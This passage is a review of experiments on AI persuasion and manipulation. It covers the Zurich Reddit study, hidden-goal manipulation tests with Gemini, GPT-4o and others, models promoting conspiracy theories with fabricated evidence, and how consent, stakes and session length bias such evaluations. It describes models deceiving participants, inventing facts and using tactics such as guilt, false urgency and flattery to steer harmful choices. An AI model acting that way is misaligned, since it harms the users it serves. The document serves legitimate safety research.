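Linch's broader argument does not depend on the percentiles. He found it more informative that the models lied so easily, and argues that the experiment's lack of ethics made it more realistic, because people who misuse AI will not ask for consent either. This is a fair point about deception by strangers online, but it applies less well to the targets, since swindlers and propagandists rarely find people who have publicly asked someone to change their minds. OpenAI described its own test results as a lower bound and noted that weeks or months of contact might have effects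 its tests had not captured.

### Whether to use the results

The moderators wanted the results to go unpublished to deter similar experiments. BroBible's *Researchers Facing Possible Legal Action After Performing Unauthorized AI Experiment* quotes them arguing that publication would encourage other researchers to intrude on communities, and that those who do so should lose the reward of publishing. Publication advances researchers' careers, so the threat of losing it gives them a reason to respect consent even where an ethics committee can only advise them.

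The argument for publishing the results is that withholding them would not undo the deception and would deprive platforms and the public of evidence that might help protect people from a danger they may already face. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias call the experiment unethical but defend the need for experiments on technology that serve the public. Their position supports doing better research more clearly than it supports using the Zurich data.

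The withdrawal prevented the paper's publication, but Linch's article shows that people still rely on its findings. Retraction Watch kept a copy of the draft after the researchers closed access to theirs. Outsiders cannot check the findings properly without the full data. Jaidka and Ahmed's study raises fewer objections because they examined only text the accounts had produced and involved no new participants.

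Refusing to cite the draft would do little to deter future misconduct now that its authors have given up publication. AI risk assessors can reasonably cite it as a warning that AI accounts with false identities can win arguments on a public forum without raising users' suspicions.

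## How a permitted experiment imitates manipulation

The Zurich accounts could use invented life stories to try to change people's real opinions because the researchers had not asked anyone's permission. Researchers who do ask have to imitate manipulation. They still have a model try to change someone's mind, but they replace whatever could hurt that person. They use a study bonus in place of savings and an invented charity in place of a real one, and they correct any false beliefs in the debriefing.

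### A hidden goal and a set of cards

The nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues worked this way. They covered public policy, finance and health, each in Britain, the United States and India. Between 838 and 1,362 people from crowd-working platforms took part in each study. The studies used Gemini 3 Pro, and Google DeepMind included some of the results in its safety report on the model.

Participants first gave their view of a question on a scale from 0 to 100. They then learned more about it in one of three ways, which the researchers assigned at random:

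- About a third talked to a model that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.
- About a third talked to a model that had a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate. Its prompt told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.
- The rest, the control group, turned over cards with short arguments on them and did not talk to a model.

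The conversations lasted at least five exchanges. Participants did not know that the model was working towards a particular answer. In the finance and health studies, they thought they were trying out a new AI platform. This setup imitates a real-world chatbot whose operator profits from one answer and does not disclose this.

The cards were one-sided too. In the policy studies, all six supported the same position, and the researchers presented them as opinions from top search results. The finance cards contained the views of supposed analysts, and the health cards contained reviews from a supposed focus group. Since the funds and supplements did not exist, the researchers had to invent the analysts' views and the reviews. So the control group also received biased and partly fictional information.

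### Invented charities, funds and supplements

Outside the laboratory, a manipulative political campaign can get people to support a cause, or pay for it, against their own judgement. Akbulut and colleagues had participants discuss real policies, such as police use of facial recognition in Britain and the United States or farm subsidies in India. The researchers then claimed to work with local civic organisations and offered each participant a petition that matched their final opinion. Participants could also donate some or all of a promised bonus, $3 in the American study, to a campaign group. The researchers had invented the groups and prohibited participants from leaving the browser window so that no one could look them up.

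The finance studies imitate the loss of someone's savings. Participants divided an imaginary $1,000 between a fund of large, established companies and a fund of risky new ones while the model argued for one of the two. They could then stake a real $1 bonus on their chosen split. A replay of past market data would supposedly double, return or halve the stake, but no replay took place. The most anyone stood to lose was 50 cents.

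Participants in the finance studies could gain a dollar or lose 50 cents, and neither fund was the wrong choice for everyone, so accepting this stake was hardly a mistake. The studies therefore show whether the model could steer people, but not whether it could steer them into a bad decision.

The health studies simulate the risk of someone taking a useless or harmful product on a chatbot's advice. Participants chose between two fictitious supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation, so nobody could be harmed by taking one. One sleep tablet supposedly worked within 20 minutes for 90 per cent of users but left 30 per cent groggy the next morning, while the alternative was slower and gentler. Participants could give up part of their bonus for a trial lasting three to seven days.

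In the finance and health studies, participants could also ask to speak to an adviser, which was free, like signing the petition. At the end, all participants watched a video and read a text about what the researchers had hidden, then took the compulsory quiz on it. This debriefing can easily correct the belief that a charity exists. It is harder to know what to do about a changed opinion on facial recognition, because there is no correct opinion to restore.

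### Strong effects on opinions, weak ones on money

Akbulut and colleagues turned the ratings into yes-or-no outcomes. They counted a belief as strengthened if the participant moved at least half of the remaining distance towards the end of the scale they already leaned to, for example from 60 to 80. They counted it as flipped if the participant started on the opposite side from the model or the cards and then crossed the midpoint. A move from 49 to 51 can therefore count as a flip, while a move from 60 to 79 is too small to count as strengthening.

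The table gives the odds of each outcome after talking to the model, relative to the odds after reading the cards, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. If an interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no difference.

| Outcome | Model's instructions | Finance | Public policy | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | Manipulate | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) |
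| Strengthened belief | Goal only | 3.53 (2.71–4.61) | 1.39 (1.12–1.73) | 0.73 (0.58–0.93) |
| Flipped belief | Manipulate | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) |
| Flipped belief | Goal only | 3.05 (2.33–3.98) | 1.83 (1.43–2.35) | 0.79 (0.62–1.02) |
| Signed petition or sought advice | Manipulate | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) |
| Signed petition or sought advice | Goal only | 1.16 (0.93–1.45) | 1.25 (1.06–1.48) | 1.05 (0.85–1.29) |
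| Committed bonus money | Manipulate | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |
| Committed bonus money | Goal only | 1.38 (1.16–1.63) | 1.25 (0.98–1.58) | 1.02 (0.77–1.36) |

The model was most effective in finance. Among participants whose first choice already matched the side being promoted, 17 per cent of those who read the cards strengthened that choice, compared with 49 per cent of those who talked to the model when it was instructed to manipulate them. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that conversation may have helped people engage with the technical details. If so, part of the project's largest effect came from good explanation rather than manipulation.

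The model affected what participants did with money much less than it affected their opinions. In finance, 52 per cent of card readers staked bonus money, compared with 62 per cent of those who talked to the model when it had manipulative instructions. In the policy studies, 12 per cent of card readers donated, compared with just under 15 per cent in each group that talked to the model, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

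The results in health were weak even though 55 per cent of those who began by preferring the other supplement switched after talking to the model with instructions to manipulate. But 46 per cent switched after seeing only the cards, compared with 31 per cent in public policy and 35 per cent in finance, perhaps because people trusted what looked like other customers' reviews. Participants also found the model less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health than on the other subjects, which Akbulut and colleagues think may be a side effect of its safety training.

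Results also differed by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, and British and American participants differed from each other in 5 of 12. In public policy and health, Indian participants strengthened their beliefs less often but were more willing to commit money or take the free action. However, these comparisons combine the groups within each country, so they show how often people there changed their minds or paid, not how much the model added beyond the cards. The policies discussed also varied, so Indian participants may have responded differently because of the topic, such as farm subsidies. Developers still have good reason not to assume that results from Americans apply to everyone else.

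### More tactics without more success

The researchers used another language model to check every reply in the policy conversations for manipulative tactics. These were appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, disparagement of an out-group, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, and attempts to make participants doubt their sources of information or their own perception. The model detected at least one of these tactics in 30.3 per cent of replies when the persuading model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when it had only a goal.

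In the policy studies, the two groups that talked to the model did not differ significantly in changed beliefs, petitions or donations, so the extra tactics brought no measurable gain. Across all three subjects, instructions to manipulate made a significant difference in 3 of 12 comparisons, two of them in health.

One reason may be that the group with the milder model was also exposed to manipulation. If tactics were spread evenly over replies, 84 per cent of five-reply conversations would contain at least one tactic when the model had manipulative instructions, and 37 per cent would when it did not. The experiment compared more manipulation with less, and had no group that argued with a scrupulously honest model.

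The counts are also uncertain, because manipulation can be hard to recognise even with a clear definition, for example in a sentence about the risks of police surveillance. The judging model agreed with experts about 95 per cent of the time on clear examples, but it matched people's labels only 57 per cent of the time on a set of difficult ones. When experts labelled a few of the difficult cases, they agreed with the model only slightly more often than chance, and with ordinary raters no more often than chance.

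Participants were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to do so where it disparaged an out-group or cast doubt on other sources. No tactic was significantly correlated with what participants did afterwards. The belief results are only correlations, so they do not prove that appeals to guilt backfire. The model may have used them when a participant was already resisting. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to assign tactics to participants at random.

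Ethics limited the model's instructions as well as the stakes. Akbulut and colleagues also had the model talk to simulated participants, and explain that they could prompt it to behave more adversarially there than was acceptable with people. The human studies therefore did not use the most adversarial instructions available. The researchers also acknowledge that they tested only text conversations between one person and one model, left out highly personalised techniques aimed at vulnerable people, and did not cover mental health, companionship or romance.

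### Planting a false belief and removing it

A preference for a risky fund is neither true nor false, so changing it doesn't show whether models can make people believe falsehoods. To test that, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss conspiracy theories with a model.

Each participant named a theory they were unsure about, for example that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. They rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75. This let them compare similar people, since firm believers and firm sceptics differ in many other ways. An automated fact-check classified 91 per cent of the theories as false. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against each participant's theory.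 The conversations had a median length of five to ten minutes.

The researchers ran four experiments. The prompt allowed the model to invent evidence in three of them and required accurate and truthful arguments in the other. The table shows the average change in belief, in points.

| Model | Rise when it argued for the theory | Fall when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
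| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be truthful | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

Every model allowed to lie could move people substantially in either direction, except GPT-5.2, which mostly declined to promote the theories. Very large shifts were more common towards the truth. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of participants moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for it.

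Every group in these experiments was exposed to persuasion. For the first model in the table, random assignment establishes a gap of about 26 points between people who heard the case for a theory and people who heard the case against it. Splitting that gap into a rise of 13.6 and a fall of 12.1 assumes that beliefs would otherwise have stayed the same. Costello and colleagues based this assumption on earlier studies in which people who chatted with a model about an unrelated topic barely changed their beliefs.

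Participants also varied widely around the average. The researchers estimated that the gap between hearing one side and hearing the other was 17.5 points in the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 points in the most movable quarter. People who trusted AI more were easier to move in both directions.

False claims helped the models persuade people, but they were not essential. When standard GPT-4o promoted a theory, 23 per cent of its checkable claims were false. Requiring it to be truthful reduced this to 6 per cent and shrank the rise in belief by almost two-thirds, partly because the truthful model failed to argue for the theory in 15 per cent of conversations and often ended up arguing against it. Where it did argue for the theory, it still achieved 64 per cent of the original effect, largely by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Such an argument misrepresents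 the evidence even if every sentence in it is true, so it still counts as manipulation.

People can also do harm by spreading what a model has persuaded them to believe. The researchers did not want participants to publish conspiracy theories, so they asked them to write a mock social media post and rate how likely they would be to share it. With Claude, Gemini and Grok, the share of participants willing to post in favour of the theory rose by 4 to 9 percentage points, but none of these increases was statistically significant. Participants believed the theory somewhat more, but not many said they had become willing to defend it in public.

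### Why the correction mattered

Anyone who had talked to a model that promoted a theory then went through a two-stage correction. They first read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood they had probably seen false claims. They then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o. This copy had the whole earlier conversation, including the hidden instructions, and rebutted the false claims one by one.

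The participant who worried about chemicals from aircraft rated their belief at 49 at the start, 99 after GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence, and 10 after the correction. That case is extreme, but average belief also rose and then fell below its starting level. In the first experiment, it fell by 19.2 points after the correction and ended 5.8 points below the start. With standard GPT-4o, it fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below.

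The ethical case for this design depends heavily on the correction. The consent form disclosed that information in the study might not be accurate, which is a much weaker warning than saying that a model might lie about a theory the participant half believes. If researchers planted a false belief and didn't correct it, that could count as a significant lasting harm, which would rule out the American exemption for benign interventions. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's ethics committee classed the research as exempt. The researchers also had reason to expect the correction to work, because some of them had earlier found that conversations with a model reduce belief in conspiracy theories. They measured the effect of the debriefing, and on average participants left with more accurate beliefs than they started with.

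The measurement has weaknesses. Participants gave the final rating just after reading that the AI had probably misled them, so some may have given the answer that now seemed expected. Although the average fell below its starting point, some individuals may have stayed above theirs. The correction dealt with only one theory, but the first conversation had also raised trust in AI and belief in other conspiracy theories. The researchers did not measure either of these again after the correction.

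These weaknesses are a better reason for a follow-up survey some weeks later than for a ban. Without a correction, hundreds of people would have left the study with a stronger belief in something false. But because the researchers have to correct that belief within minutes, such a study cannot show how long it would have lasted.

### Choices with a wrong answer

A false belief may not lead to a bad decision. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested decisions directly, using problems with one good answer and three harmful ones. Each of their 233 participants worked through three problems, either all financial or all emotional, with help from GPT-4o.

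In the financial problems, a fictional user wanted a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine or a website for buying clothes. One option met the user's needs and budget. The others imitated common traps: a product that probably did not exist, one with expensive features the user had not asked for, and one with a low initial price and a costly subscription. None of the options had a brand name, and nobody bought anything.

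The emotional problems concerned low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work. The good option was to deal with the situation actively, and the harmful ones were withdrawal, venting and self-blame. In real life, a chatbot might push a distressed user towards withdrawal to make them more dependent on it. In the experiment, participants advised an imaginary person, and the researchers excluded anyone who reported a current physical or mental illness.

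Participants rated all four options, talked to the model for at least ten turns and rated the options again. A neutral version of the model tried to help. A manipulative version had a hidden goal, with 100 points for getting the participant to prefer a particular harmful option, 50 for another and none for the good option. A third version had the same goal and points, plus a list of established manipulative tactics such as flattery, false urgency and guilt. All three versions received the participant's personality test results.

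| Change in the top-rated option | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and list of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial, for the worse | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial, for the better | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional, for the worse | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional, for the better | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The differences are large, but not everyone in the first row had abandoned a good choice, because Sabour and colleagues also counted a switch from one harmful option to another as a change for the worse. The percentages are of decisions, and each person made three. The hidden goal still had a strong effect in a statistical model that accounted for this.

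As in the policy studies by Akbulut and colleagues, the list of tactics made no detectable difference to these decisions. This does not mean that tactics are useless, because the version without the list also had instructions to reason about the participant's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities before replying. GPT-4o could therefore find tactics by itself and may not have needed the list. With the list, it tended to use pleasant methods. The most common was to link the harmful option with good feelings, which it did in 30 per cent of its financial replies and 46 per cent of its emotional ones. It used guilt in no more than about 5 per cent of either.

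Most participants noticed nothing wrong, and more than three-quarters in every group described the model as helpful. In the financial problems, 13 per cent of participants whose model had the hidden goal mentioned signs of influence without being asked, as did 29 per cent of those whose model also had the list. In the emotional problems, fewer than 10 per cent did. The University of Hong Kong's ethics committee had approved the study, and the instructions described it as research on personalised AI assistance. Afterwards, the researchers revealed its real purpose and explained the best answer to each problem. That explanation mattered most for the emotional problems, because participants might otherwise have left with a more favourable view of self-blame.

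### How much of the influence was improper?

The sizes of these effects are not directly comparable because each study used a different baseline. Akbulut and colleagues compared the model with one-sided cards, and Costello and colleagues compared arguments for a theory with arguments against it. In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, the neutral model gave good advice, so the gap between 28.3 and 61.4 per cent combines the damage from a manipulative adviser with the loss of a helpful one. The rate for users with no adviser might have fallen somewhere in between.

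It is also unclear how much the improper methods contributed. The best evidence that they mattered is that requiring GPT-4o to be truthful weakened its case for conspiracy theories, even where the model complied. But participants in that experiment were on average 11 years younger than those who had talked to standard GPT-4o without the requirement, and the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two groups. Naming specific tricks added little in either of the experiments that tested it, which suggests the methods may not have mattered much.

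These findings can be reconciled. A model with a goal and permission to mislead seems to pick effective methods without further instructions, and the obvious tricks may not be effective.

The experiments do show that models can mislead people. When allowed to lie, most of the models Costello and colleagues tested raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 12 to 23 points in a few minutes. Given hidden goals, GPT-4o steered many participants towards options that would have hurt the person they were advising, and Gemini 3 Pro got somewhat more people to stake a dollar than a set of cards did. The most money any participant thought they were giving up was a bonus of about $3.

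## Which way consent, small stakes and short sessions bias the result

A test with a $3 bonus at stake will probably give a wrong estimate of how much a model could influence what people do with their savings, but the estimate could be too high or too low. The direction of the error is crucial to an inability argument. If the test overstates how persuasive models are elsewhere, a low score is reassuring because the true figure is even lower. If the test understates it, a low score may only reflect the test's limits.

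### Consent as a warning

Volunteers learn from consent forms that they are in a study, and sometimes that a model may try to influence or mislead them. Two research teams measured how much persuasion weakens when people see a similar message just before the conversation. One team studied whether claims that a chatbot is politically biased make it less persuasive, and the other looked for a way to protect users. Neither team studied consent, but some of their messages resemble sentences that an ethics committee might require.

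DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 people talk to ChatGPT about an economic belief that they held and most academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. The model had three replies in which to change the person's mind, and instructions not to fabricate evidence. Before the conversation, each participant saw one of four screens, chosen at random:

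- a blank waiting screen
- a general notice that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts and are not a definitive source of truth
- a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political side the participant opposed
- the same warning, with facts about the political donations and remarks of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photograph of him with a politician from the opposing party

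On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points after the blank screen but by 0.86 after the warning with the photograph. That warning cut persuasion by 28 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 16 to 40 per cent. The version without Altman cut it by 23 per cent. In the transcripts, people who had seen the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, which may explain the reduction. There was little sign that they had lost interest or simply dismissed what the model wrote.

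The general notice, which is closest to the wording of an ordinary consent form, had no detectable effect on persuasion. The estimated loss was 0.03 points. Its standard error implies an interval from a gain of 0.15 points to a loss of 0.20, so the notice could still have removed up to a sixth of the persuasive effect.

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) found that a different general warning worked well. They ran two experiments with a total of 3,208 Americans. In one, GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy, using either facts or emotional appeals. In the other, Grok 4.5 discussed one of fifteen political questions. The model argued against the participant's initial view, or took a random side if that view was near the middle of the scale. The warning explained that people can prompt language models "to persuade or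 manipulate" and that models may present information selectively. In the Grok experiment, a further group also learned which answer the model would argue for.

Across both experiments, the warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48.1 per cent (interval 36.8 to 59.5 per cent). Revealing the model's side had no detectable effect beyond that of the general warning. People's overall trust in generative AI did not fall significantly, so the warning seems to have made them wary of this particular conversation.

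The reduction may be less than half. When Orchinik and Rand pooled their results in points instead of percentages, the warnings removed 2.1 points, about a quarter of the 8.4 points that people moved on average without a warning. The two calculations weight the topics differently, so neither is conclusive.

The wording may explain why one general message worked and the other did not. DiGiuseppe and Robison's notice described bias as a flaw that developers try to correct, while Orchinik and Rand's warning mentioned motives and manipulation. If so, a consent form stating that some information may be inaccurate, as in the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, probably reduces a study's effect only slightly. A form stating that the model may try to manipulate the reader could reduce the effect by a quarter to a half.

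Evaluators could correct for this loss if they knew its size. Suppose people who have read a frank consent form move by 10 points. Without the form, they would have moved by 10 / 0.72 = 13.9 points if it removed 28 per cent of the effect, or by 10 / 0.52 = 19.2 points if it removed 48 per cent. But both experiments concerned political and economic opinions, and Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs. Their control group had also given informed consent, so the comparison measures what a warning adds to consent, not how people would have behaved if they had not known they were in a study.

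*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) also reports that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduces persuasion. Of the 1,025 participants who reached a disclosure, only five quit while it was on the screen, so disclosure seems to change how people respond without causing many to quit.

Warning shoppers had less effect. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had a chatbot promote sponsored products. When they labelled these products and told participants in advance that the chatbot would promote some of them, 55.5 per cent chose one. This was 5.7 percentage points fewer than without the disclosure, a difference that could be due to chance. When they instead instructed the model to conceal its intent, only 40.7 per cent chose a sponsored product. Instructions to be covert are common in manipulation tests, and this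 result suggests they can weaken the model's effect.

### Who people think they are talking to

An ethics committee may also want participants to know that their partner is an AI, which could make the model more persuasive. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise, with a language model that argued against their view. Some thought they were talking to a chatbot and others thought they were talking to another participant. Those who thought their partner was a chatbot argued less and were persuaded more.

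Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind and see little point in trying to change a machine's. Arguing also makes people think of more reasons for their own view, which strengthens it. Further experiments support this account. The chatbot's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that the AI was open to persuasion, or gave them the goal of persuading it. The advantage disappeared when participants received a message they could not reply to.

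Together with the experiments on warnings, this suggests that telling people their partner is an AI may make them argue less, while telling them it has an agenda makes them argue more. A typical consent form for a manipulation study would disclose both, but no experiment described here measured the combined effect.

The label does not matter in every setting. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that talking to an AI weakened conspiracy beliefs whether or not people recognised it as one. People also don't always believe what researchers tell them. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) truthfully told some participants they would chat with another person, and promised that the study involved no deception. Only 64 per cent of those who received advice from a person believed they were chatting with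 one. If similar doubts arise in other studies, comparing people by what researchers told them will understate the effect of what they believe.

Telling participants that they are talking to an AI makes a test of ordinary chatbots more realistic, because users of those chatbots already know this. In a test of romance scams or fake accounts, the same label removes part of the deception. People may argue less with a model that admits to being an AI, but the model cannot then credibly claim to be a lonely widower or a survivor of abuse. A labelled test could therefore overstate or understate what the same model would achieve under a false identity.

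### What a pound can show

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the strongest tests with money at stake. The team, mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. Leading models competed with ordinary people, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, elite debaters and professional canvassers. The human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000. Participants did not learn whether their partner was a person or a model.

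Three of the experiments concerned political opinions. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, elite debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the models shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters against the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap.

In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers tried to raise money for Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. After a conversation that typically lasted ten minutes, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.4p compared with the neutral chat, and the model raised it by 17.2p.

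The sums behind this striking ratio are tiny. Participants earned about £12 an hour, so 17.2p was less than a minute's pay. The ratio is also uncertain, because the interval for the canvassers' effect runs from zero to 12.8p. The model's instructions were to explain what a donation would achieve, which it could do entirely honestly. The experiment shows that a model can beat professionals at getting people to give away small sums, which is evidence about efficacy but not specifically about manipulation.

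Small stakes could bias a test in either direction. People may give away a bonus more easily than money they had before the study began, which would make the model look more persuasive than it is. But manipulators can also exploit the fear of losing a home or the hope of recovering lost savings. A stake of a pound doesn't provoke those feelings, so the test could understate how persuasive the model would be when people have more to lose or recover. Researchers could learn more by varying the stake.

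*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) varied the stakes over a narrow range, randomly giving participants a bonus of £0.50, £1, £2 or £4. Models that argued for a campaign group's petition raised the average donation to that group by 8p, or 4.9 per cent of the bonus. With bonuses of £2 and £4, the increase was 12p, about 4 per cent of the average £3. The increase was therefore larger in pence with larger bonuses, but slightly smaller as a share of the bonus. These data don't justify applying the 4 per cent share to $500, which would give $20, because $500 is about a hundred times the largest bonus tested.

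Maier and colleagues used a larger sum. Their participants decided how much of a £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Those who first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 pledged an average of £25.80, compared with £28.30 for those who discussed it with another participant and £30.40 for those who didn't discuss it. The differences were not statistically significant.

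This does not show that higher stakes protect people, because ChatGPT had no instructions to persuade anyone. The stakes were also lower than they look. If only one of the roughly 420 people who made a decision won the prize, promising all of it to charity would have cost each of them 23p on average. The certain £1 bonus in the canvassing experiment would then have been the larger stake.

### Changing minds and getting people to act

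Asking people what they think is much easier than observing what they do. If models that changed opinions more also changed behaviour more, measuring opinions would be a good substitute for measuring behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested whether this holds in two experiments with 14,779 people in Britain. After a conversation of about seven minutes, participants could sign a real petition on a separate website with their name and email address. The petitions covered subjects such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty and the treatment of pigs.

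Persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other, compared with a neutral chat. But the combinations of model and instructions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second.

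Those correlations are less conclusive than they look because they are based on only 15 and 8 data points. By the standard formula, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about −0.47 to 0.55 for the first and about −0.60 to 0.79 for the second. Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that effects on opinions and effects on signing are linked, but they could not rule out a fairly strong link.

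Their evidence on methods is more convincing. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of the eight strategies for getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 points for a prompt that let the model combine all the strategies. The models changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, and changed behaviour mainly among those who did.

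A developer who measures only opinions could therefore choose the wrong prompt for bringing out a model's effect on behaviour, and would miss people who already agree and need only encouragement to act. Many victims of manipulation already want what the manipulator offers. Someone who hopes to get rich, for example, can send money to a fraudulent fund without changing their opinion of wealth.

Studies can also overstate a model's practical effect if they measure only beliefs. In the finance studies by Akbulut and colleagues, the model changed what people believed far more than what they did with money.

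Researchers cannot safely rely on asking people afterwards what they did. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment during the 2024 American elections, compared participants' answers with voting records and found that 28 per cent of participants had reported voting when they had not.

### Paid to pay attention

Paid participants read and reply to the model's messages because the study requires it. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to start similar conversations outside a paid study. They spent about $200 on advertisements inviting people on Meta's platforms to chat with an AI. The advertisements reached 14,523 accounts and led to 650 clicks, but only 55 people wrote anything to the chatbot.

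When the researchers offered $1 for a conversation, 248 people took the survey, but the user wrote nothing in 59 per cent of the conversations. Only 73 people replied at least twice. By contrast, about 95 per cent of the participants whom Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues matched with a partner stayed long enough to give a final answer.

The effect on a whole population depends on how far a conversation moves people and how many people have one. If a conversation moves people by 8 points, and 55 of the 14,523 people reached have one, the average shift among those reached is 8 × 55 / 14,523 = 0.03 points. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that the main constraint is getting people's attention, and that models' persuasiveness will matter less than many people fear. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues, which suggests that chatbots make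 campaigns cheaper without transforming them. It puts the cost of persuading one voter with a chatbot at $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning.

This argument applies well to political advertising, where a campaign needs to reach many people who would rather do something else. It applies less well to fraud, since a scammer can ignore the 14,468 people who did not respond. It hardly applies to a chatbot that people already use every day, because its users start the conversations. Forced attention makes experiments overstate the reach of unwanted messages, but we can infer little from this about what a popular assistant could do to its own users.

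Participants may also guess which answer the researchers want and give it. The usual control group does not remove this error, because someone who has just heard a model argue for a petition knows which answer would count as success, while someone who chatted about recycling does not. Subtracting the control group's change would still leave any agreement given out of politeness in the result.

The available evidence suggests that participants' wish to please the researchers is a modest problem in many experiments. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a study of more than 12,000 participants in which Mummolo and Peterson found that explicitly telling people what the researchers expected did not change the results. In the experiment on social media creators, 73 per cent of respondents named studying political influence as a likely purpose, but the researchers saw several signs that a wish to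 please did not drive the results. For instance, respondents did not report attending more protests, although that would also have looked good. Neither study involved conversations in which a model pressed for a particular answer. Measuring real signatures and donations is a better safeguard than relying on either finding, because participants then have to give something up to please the researchers.

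### A few minutes, measured at once

Most of these experiments measure their result immediately after one short conversation, when the arguments are fresh, which overstates the conversation's lasting effect. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues invited all their participants to a follow-up survey, about four to ten months after most of them had taken part. The effects on opinions had shrunk substantially, whether the persuader had been a person or a model. The researchers also gave people from the charity experiment a new £1 bonus and could no longer detect any effect on donations.

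Fading matters less when the harm comes from a single irreversible act, such as sending money to a fraudster. The victim only has to stay persuaded until the money has gone, so the immediate effect is the relevant one. Fading matters more in a political campaign, which needs voters to stay persuaded until election day.

A short session also limits how much a model can write. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues made models reply at the length and speed of human debaters, the models' effect fell by 4.2 points and their advantage over coached debaters disappeared. The restricted models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the unrestricted ones. Strict limits on reply length can therefore make a model look weaker, at least in studies of opinions, where facts have the most influence.

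More conversations could add to the effect or merely repeat it. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) found that people stayed partly anchored to their initial opinions even after repeated exposure to AI arguments. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues call for tests of whether repeated conversations sustain or compound persuasion. A single-session study cannot settle this, and it misses effects that take time to develop, such as attachment or dependence. So a low score after ten minutes is weak evidence about how a model affects someone who talks to it every evening.

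### Harms too rare to appear

Even a test without any of these errors could miss a serious harm that affects very few people. If each participant has the same small probability p of harm, the probability that a study of n people contains no case is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). This falls to 5 per cent when np is about 3. A study that finds no cases can therefore rule out only rates above about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

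Google DeepMind's nine studies had 10,101 participants. If none of them had suffered a particular serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3 / 10,101, or about 1 in 3,400. Among a billion users, that would be about 300,000 people. Only about two-thirds of the participants talked to a model, and counting only them raises the upper limit to about 1 in 2,200, or 450,000 people.

Researchers would need about 30,000 participants to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects 1 person in 10,000. A study of 10,101 people would have a 36 per cent chance of including no cases.

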